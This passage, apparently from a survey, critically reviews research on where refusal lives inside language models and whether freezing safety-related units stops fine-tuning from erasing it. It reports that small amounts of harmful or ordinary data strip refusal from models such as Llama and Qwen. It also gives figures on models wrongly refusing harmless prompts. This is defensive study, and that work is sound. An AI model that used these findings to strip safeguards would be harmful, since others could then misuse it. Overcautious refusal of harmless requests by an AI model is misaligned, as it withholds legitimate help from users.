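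Li and Kim's own count of units gives a reason to doubt that refusal depends on only a few components. In Llama 2 7B Chat, 70.6% of all units and 96.3% of those in the attention modules are complex. Li and Kim think these units mainly supply general knowledge that both safety and utility require. A model presumably needs some of that knowledge to recognise a harmful request. The safety-critical units might then only turn this recognition into a refusal, which would explain why removing them is so damaging. Pruning alone can't confirm that the two kinds of unit have these separate roles.

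Chen, Wang and colleagues tested more directly whether a small set of neurons is sufficient for safe behavior. For each new token, they ran a safety-trained model and a model without safety training on the same text, copied the activations of selected neurons from the first into the second, and let the second write the token. Copying about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of those in the three models they studied, restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance on their harm measure. Copying random neurons had no such effect. Copying the same selected neurons into base models recovered less, about two thirds of the difference in harm scores.

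This is better evidence for a small set of neurons than pruning provides, but it has two limits. First, the copied activations came from a complete safety-trained model, so the rest of that model may have helped compute the decision that those activations carried. Second, the researchers' training method could only rescale the activations of feedforward neurons, so safety training had to work through such neurons. The researchers also found that the neurons important for safety overlapped heavily with those important for helpfulness, and that the two goals required different activations from them.

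### Can safety be separated from general learning?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a part of a model's learning that is specific to safety. They split the change that alignment makes to each weight matrix into directions, which are patterns of change across many weights at once, and ranked the directions by how much of the change each accounts for. If the linear subspace formed by the top directions encodes safety, training on harmful material should change the weights within it more than training on maths does.

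The researchers tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned them on maths problems, on harmful answers or on a mixture, then kept only the part of the resulting change that lay along the top directions. For comparison, they kept the part along an equal number of random directions. Neither harmful nor harmless training favoured the top directions, but changes along those directions affected behaviour more and tended to strengthen both useful and harmful learning.

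Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for example, was trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful material. Keeping the top half of the directions gave 55% accuracy on GSM8K and a harmfulness score of 1.80 out of 5, while keeping a random half gave 52% to 53% and 1.63 to 1.68. These differences are modest. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top half raised harmfulness to 1.60, compared with 1.46 to 1.48 for a random half, but did not improve accuracy.

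Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different kinds of training. If a separate safety subspace existed, harmful training and safety training should act on it in opposite ways. Instead, harmful training overlapped more with maths training than with alignment. In models that had received only safety training, the greatest overlap was between safety training and maths training.

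These findings contradict the SSAH less than they might seem to. A linear subspace can combine small contributions from every neuron, so it differs from a set of neurons. A group of 1.3% of units could be vital to refusal yet account for little of the total change in the weights, which would make it hard to see among the top directions. Li and Kim also agree that safety and utility are "deeply intertwined" in most of the model. The results do count against the stronger idea that safety occupies a separate part of the model, which developers could isolate without affecting general learning.

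Ponkshe and colleagues found no separate region for harmful prompts in the models' activations either. This is compatible with the clusters of harmful and harmless requests that Zhao, Huang and colleagues reported. The overlap measure compares the main directions in which activations vary, and two clusters can vary in the same directions and still be some distance apart.

### Does the training method matter?

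Refusal might also depend on a few components in one model and many in another. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse. Plain fine-tuning used example answers. Reasoning training added a written explanation of why a request was safe or harmful. Preference training used pairs of better and worse answers.

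Swapping activations between harmful and harmless prompts showed how much each component affected refusal. Components with a positive effect promote refusal, and those with a negative effect suppress it. In Llama, the dominant component after plain fine-tuning was a single attention head with an effect of −0.33. After reasoning training, it was a feedforward module with an effect of +0.90. After preference training, the effects were spread over many feedforward modules.

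In Gemma, by contrast, plain fine-tuning and preference training both produced similar effects across all the components tested, from +0.24 to +0.47. Reasoning training produced uneven effects, with a few feedforward modules dominating. In Qwen, feedforward modules dominated regardless of the training method. The training method therefore changes how concentrated refusal is, but not in the same way for every model.

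The methods also produced very different behaviour. The table gives the ASR on a set of harmful requests called StrongREJECT, followed by the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts that the model wrongly refused:

| ASR / wrongful refusals | Base model | Plain fine-tuning | Reasoning training | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% / 6.0% | 34.3% / 59.6% | 6.7% / 42.8% | 1.2% / 34.4% |
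| Gemma 2 9B | 72.1% / 0.4% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% / 17.2% | 7.4% / 62.4% | 4.3% / 24.0% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between three goals: refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety that does not reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. None of the methods achieved all three. For example, preference training spread refusal evenly through Gemma and stopped every StrongREJECT attack, but the model refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts, and adjusting a single attention head did not fix this. Reasoning training almost eliminated Gemma's wrongful refusals, but it left refusal more concentrated and made answers take more computation to produce.

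How well safety separates from general ability also varied by model. When the researchers pushed the activations of the Llama model with plain fine-tuning strongly towards refusal, its accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero. When they did the same to Gemma, its accuracy stayed between 53% and 55%.

The comparison of methods is not perfectly controlled, because preference training used 11,179 prompts while the other two methods used 20,000. Nguyen and colleagues also measured whole attention heads and feedforward modules. A module contains thousands of neurons, so their results can't confirm or refute a figure such as 1.3% of units.

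*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence about neurons. In four models, a new fine-tuning method made refusal much more robust to removing safety neurons, and removing them reduced ordinary accuracy more than before. The fragility Li and Kim measured may therefore come from how Meta and Mistral trained their models, and other training could make refusal depend less on a few units.

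## Why does fine-tuning undo refusal, and can freezing components prevent it?

Fine-tuning can make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues trace this to the first few tokens of an answer, which fine-tuning changes fastest. Li and Kim think fine-tuning repurposes units that the model had used for safety. Freezing those units (leaving their weights unchanged during training) reduces the loss of safety, but they don't show that the benefit comes from freezing those units in particular. Tests on other models suggest that heavier fine-tuning weakens safety even when parts of the model are frozen.

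### How much harmless data does it take?

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Screening the data helps little because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, harmless examples contain nothing for a toxicity filter to detect.

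The size of the effect varies a lot with the model and the training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on maths problems, its ASR rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%, while training on dialogue summaries raised it to 23.4%. Gemma 7B's ASR stayed below 3% whether it was trained on maths problems, dialogue summaries or database queries. Guo and colleagues' training also reduced general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

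### The first tokens change fastest

Fine-tuning tries to reduce the loss on each token of the example answers, which is

−log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

The loss is large when the model assigns a low probability to the next token. In the earlier example, the first token of a harmful answer had a probability of 0.001 and each later token 0.9, so the losses are 6.9 for the first token and 0.1 for each later one. Training on harmful answers therefore has the strongest effect on the opening tokens, where safety training had made most of its changes.

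When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the first few tokens of the answers had the largest losses and gradients (which determine how training changes the weights). The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The argument is less direct for harmless data, since the model was not refusing the requests in that data before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues think early tokens may matter there too. One plausible reason is that ordinary datasets contain almost no refusals, so training on them could make the model more likely to start its response by complying, whatever the request.

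They tested the explanation by designing a loss that limits how far the early tokens can move from the original model's predictions. In effect, it multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

w_t = 2 / [1 + (π_new / π_aligned)^β_t]

Here π_new and π_aligned are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original model give to the token, and β_t sets the strength of the limit. The two probabilities are equal at the start of training, so w_t is 1 and the token trains normally. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for every token after that. If a token becomes ten times as likely during training, w_t drops to 0.02 with β_t = 2 and learning on that token nearly stops, while with β_t = 0.1 w_t is still 0.89.

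After training on the harmful examples, Llama 2's ASR was 88.9% with the ordinary loss and 4.6% with the constrained one. For Gemma, the figures were 81.6% and 1.9%. The constrained loss also kept ASR at 3.2% after training on dialogue summaries, and summary quality barely fell. However, Llama 2 learned less maths with the constrained loss, reaching 37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%.

This is strong evidence for the early-token explanation, because protecting those tokens prevented most of the damage. It doesn't show which components inside the model produce them. The defence also works only if whoever runs the training chooses to use it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could use it, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead.

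### Do units switch from safety to utility?

Li and Kim looked for an explanation in the model's individual units. They sorted the units of Llama 2 7B Chat into the four groups before and after fine-tuning it on Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions. Each figure in the table is a percentage of all the model's units.

| Group before fine-tuning | Redundant after | Safety-critical after | Utility-critical after | Complex after |
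|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant (14.86) | 7.38 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 7.44 |
| Safety-critical (1.30) | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Utility-critical (13.27) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 12.14 | 1.12 |
| Complex (70.57) | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 69.19 |
| Total after | 7.44 | 0.45 | 13.51 | 78.60 |

Li and Kim conclude that a model learns a new task by converting units that had contributed to safety, and they write that many safety-critical and complex units become utility-critical. The table supports only part of this. About a third of the safety-critical units stayed safety-critical and the rest became complex. To two decimal places, none became utility-critical. Some complex units did become utility-critical, but 1.12 points moved the other way, and the utility-critical group grew by only 0.24 points overall. The largest change was that redundant units became complex, which has little to do with the loss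 of safety.

A unit that moves from safety-critical to complex may still contribute as much to refusal, because the groups depend on the difference between its safety and utility scores, and its utility score may have risen. In the earlier invented example, unit A had a safety score of 8 and a utility score of 1. If fine-tuning raised its utility score to 7, it would count as complex even though its safety score hadn't changed. The table is good evidence that few units remain dedicated to safety after fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that this is why refusal fails.

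### Freezing the safety units

If losing these units' safety function causes the failure, keeping their weights fixed should prevent it. Li and Kim first froze all the safety-critical units and the complex units ranked highest for safety, together about 7% of Llama 2's units. In a second version, they froze all the complex units as well. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, as judged by Llama3-Guard.

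| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lighter freeze | Stronger freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
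| Mistral 7B Instruct, GSM8K | 45.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 80.3% |

Freezing helped in every case, but it never came close to preserving the original level of safety. On Dolly, the lighter freeze prevented 44% of the increase in Llama 2's ASR and only 15% of the increase in Llama 3's. Li and Kim reasonably attribute the weak results on Mistral to its poor safety before fine-tuning, but that can't explain the results on Llama 3, which started out fairly safe. However, they froze components only in Llama 3's first 12 layers because of computing costs, so they did not fully test the method on that model.

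The stronger freeze covers about 72% of Llama 2's units, so its results provide little evidence about whether freezing a few components is enough to protect refusal.

The frozen models learned the new data, but they needed extra training. Li and Kim gave them twice as many passes through it, which brought their training loss as low as with ordinary fine-tuning or lower. On ten general tests, they scored within about two points of the ordinarily fine-tuned models. So the safety benefit doesn't come from simply learning less.

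### Does it matter which units are frozen?

Li and Kim don't report the most useful comparison, which would be freezing an equal number of randomly chosen units. Freezing any large part of a model limits how far training can change it, so this could protect refusal regardless of what the frozen units do.

Li and Kim instead compare their method with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. After training on Alpaca, GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating to 25.2% of answers from the LoRA model, compared with 16.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.5% with the stronger freeze. Two other methods that train few parameters did about as badly as LoRA. Li and Kim take this as evidence that they identified the right components and that the benefit doesn't come from freezing alone.

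But LoRA is a poor stand-in for random freezing. Its added matrices change a layer's computations, including those that safety depends on, so it doesn't hold any part of the model's behaviour fixed. Its effect on safety also depends on the set-up. Guo and colleagues found LoRA much safer than ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1, the attack success rate was 2.4% with LoRA and 75.4% with ordinary fine-tuning after 100 examples, and 44.8% and 71.2% after 5,000.

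Comparisons with two other ways of choosing what to freeze are more informative. The first was the neuron search by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, which Li and Kim expanded to cover 6.3% of the model. After training on Alpaca, the ASR on HEx-PHI was 12.4% with those neurons frozen and 12.1% with Li and Kim's smaller selection frozen, a difference of one answer out of 330. The gap was wider on AdvBench, at 3.5% against 1.7%. Li and Kim also compared their method with freezing Shen Li and colleagues' safety layers, using 28% of the parameters in each case. The ASR on HEx-PHI was 12.1% with the layers frozen and 8.2% with Li and Kim's units frozen. Li and Kim's selection seems somewhat better, but quite different selections give much of the same protection.

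### Training around the frozen parts

Wei and colleagues had already tried freezing the weights that mattered most for refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat. Their largest freeze (67%) lowered the attack success rate from 53% to 23% after fine-tuning on ten Alpaca examples, but only from 94% to 89% after fine-tuning on 100. They suspected that fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism.

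Li and Kim reply that Wei and colleagues worked with individual weights and searched each layer separately, whereas their own method freezes whole neurons and channels chosen across the entire model. They add that it preserves safety even after training on all 52,000 examples in Alpaca.

A more basic difference between the two experiments is how much fine-tuning weakened refusal without any freezing. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, 100 Alpaca examples raised ASR on AdvBench requests to 94%, while the whole dataset raised it to only 5.3% in Li and Kim's. Both teams used the same model and counted refusal phrases, so their training settings must have differed greatly in how much damage they did. Li and Kim showed that freezing reduces mild damage, which doesn't refute a finding about severe damage.

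In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested freezing on six newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained on harmful examples and froze whole layers, so this is not a direct test of Li and Kim's units. As a control, they also froze the same number of layers elsewhere in the model, which Li and Kim did not do.

They fine-tuned each model until it stopped refusing, then copied the original model's hidden states into the damaged one, a layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusal returned. They then repeated the training with every layer up to that depth frozen, which was 18 of 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. After 100 harmful examples, all six models refused at most 4% of AdvBench requests, down from over 90% originally. Freezing the published safety layers on four older models did no better than the control.

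The results differed with very little harmful data. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama 3.1 still refused 91% to 96% of requests with the chosen layers frozen, but only 16% to 24% with the control layers frozen. The location of the frozen layers therefore matters when the damage is slight. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25.

Lee and colleagues also found good evidence for something like Wei and colleagues' new pathways. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with no layers frozen, restoring the state at layer 15 brought refusal back. When they trained it with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusal didn't return until they restored the state at layer 27 or 28. The damage had moved to layers that training could still change. A small set of components can therefore be essential to refusal in the original model even though freezing them doesn't protect it.

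Freezing did have one benefit that counting refusal phrases alone would miss. Across the six models, the share of answers with no standard refusal phrase that Llama-Guard still judged safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

### Does the model still recognise harm?

A third explanation is that the model still recognizes harm after fine-tuning, but this recognition no longer leads it to refuse. Guo and colleagues describe this as a routing failure in the last layers. In their fine-tuned Llama model, the internal signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew earlier and ended up stronger.

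Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the original model's final-layer state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal. But the final state almost directly determines the next token, so copying it would restore refusal wherever the damage was. They also found that supplying the opening of a refusal lowered the attack success rate, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model. Qi and colleagues showed that base models respond similarly, so this doesn't prove that anything from safety training survived.

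The speed of recovery is more persuasive. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The evidence would be stronger with a figure for how many safety examples a model without safety training needs to reach the same rate.

Lee and colleagues provide better evidence that recognition survives. They trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's hidden states, then applied it to the damaged models. It scored between 0.75 and 0.995, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. New classifiers scored 0.91 to 0.94 on base models and 0.95 to 0.98 on safety-trained ones, so most of the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones seems to come from pretraining. This supports the SSAH, because safety training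 would then only have to connect that information to a refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take spoken input, where fine-tuning on harmless data suppressed refusal but not the detection of harm.

Several newer defences try to protect or rebuild this connection without freezing the safety units:

- *RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves the internal representations that drive refusal while the model learns a new task, and reports attack success rates close to those of the original models.
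- *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing the original model's refusal direction into the weights after fine-tuning.
- *NeST* (2026) reverses Li and Kim's method by training only selected safety neurons and freezing everything else.

Adding safety training during pretraining doesn't reliably stop later fine-tuning from undoing refusal either. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model resisted later fine-tuning well as long as its provider could mix a few examples from its earlier instruction tuning into the new data and prompt it to make its safety judgement before answering. Without those two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.8% after fine-tuning on harmless data and from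 7.0% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful data.

### Can redundant units reduce the alignment tax?

Li and Kim also use their unit groups to explain the alignment tax, the loss of general ability that alignment training can cause. When they compared base Llama 2 7B with its chat version, most of the utility units had become complex, and nearly all the safety-critical units had come from the utility group. They infer that alignment takes capacity away from general ability. However, because the base model had no safety training, they sorted its units only into utility and redundant groups, so any useful unit that later also helped with safety would have to change groups, even if it remained just as useful.

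As a remedy, they propose training only the redundant units. They identified the least important 20% of the original LLaMA 7B, froze the rest and fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, again with twice as many passes as in full fine-tuning.

| LLaMA 7B | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU (knowledge) | BoolQ (reading) | Helpfulness, first turn (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2% | 32.2% | 75.0% | 1.3 |
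| Full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 37.8% | 79.1% | 2.8 |
| Redundant units only | 13.4% | 33.7% | 76.9% | 3.5 |

Training only the redundant units made the model a better assistant and improved its maths. But full fine-tuning had done little harm for this method to prevent, since it lowered the maths score by only 0.4 points and raised the other scores. On MMLU, the restricted model gained only 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 for full fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a fifth of the units can learn to follow instructions, but the model misses some of the other gains from full fine-tuning.

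The redundant-unit experiment provides no direct evidence about a safety tax. Li and Kim removed the safety-related examples from the data they used to find the redundant units, trained the model on general instructions, and did not measure whether it refused anything. They argue that the result should carry over to safety alignment because it is part of general alignment. But the SSAH starts from the idea that safety alignment has distinct properties, so their claim needs its own experiment.
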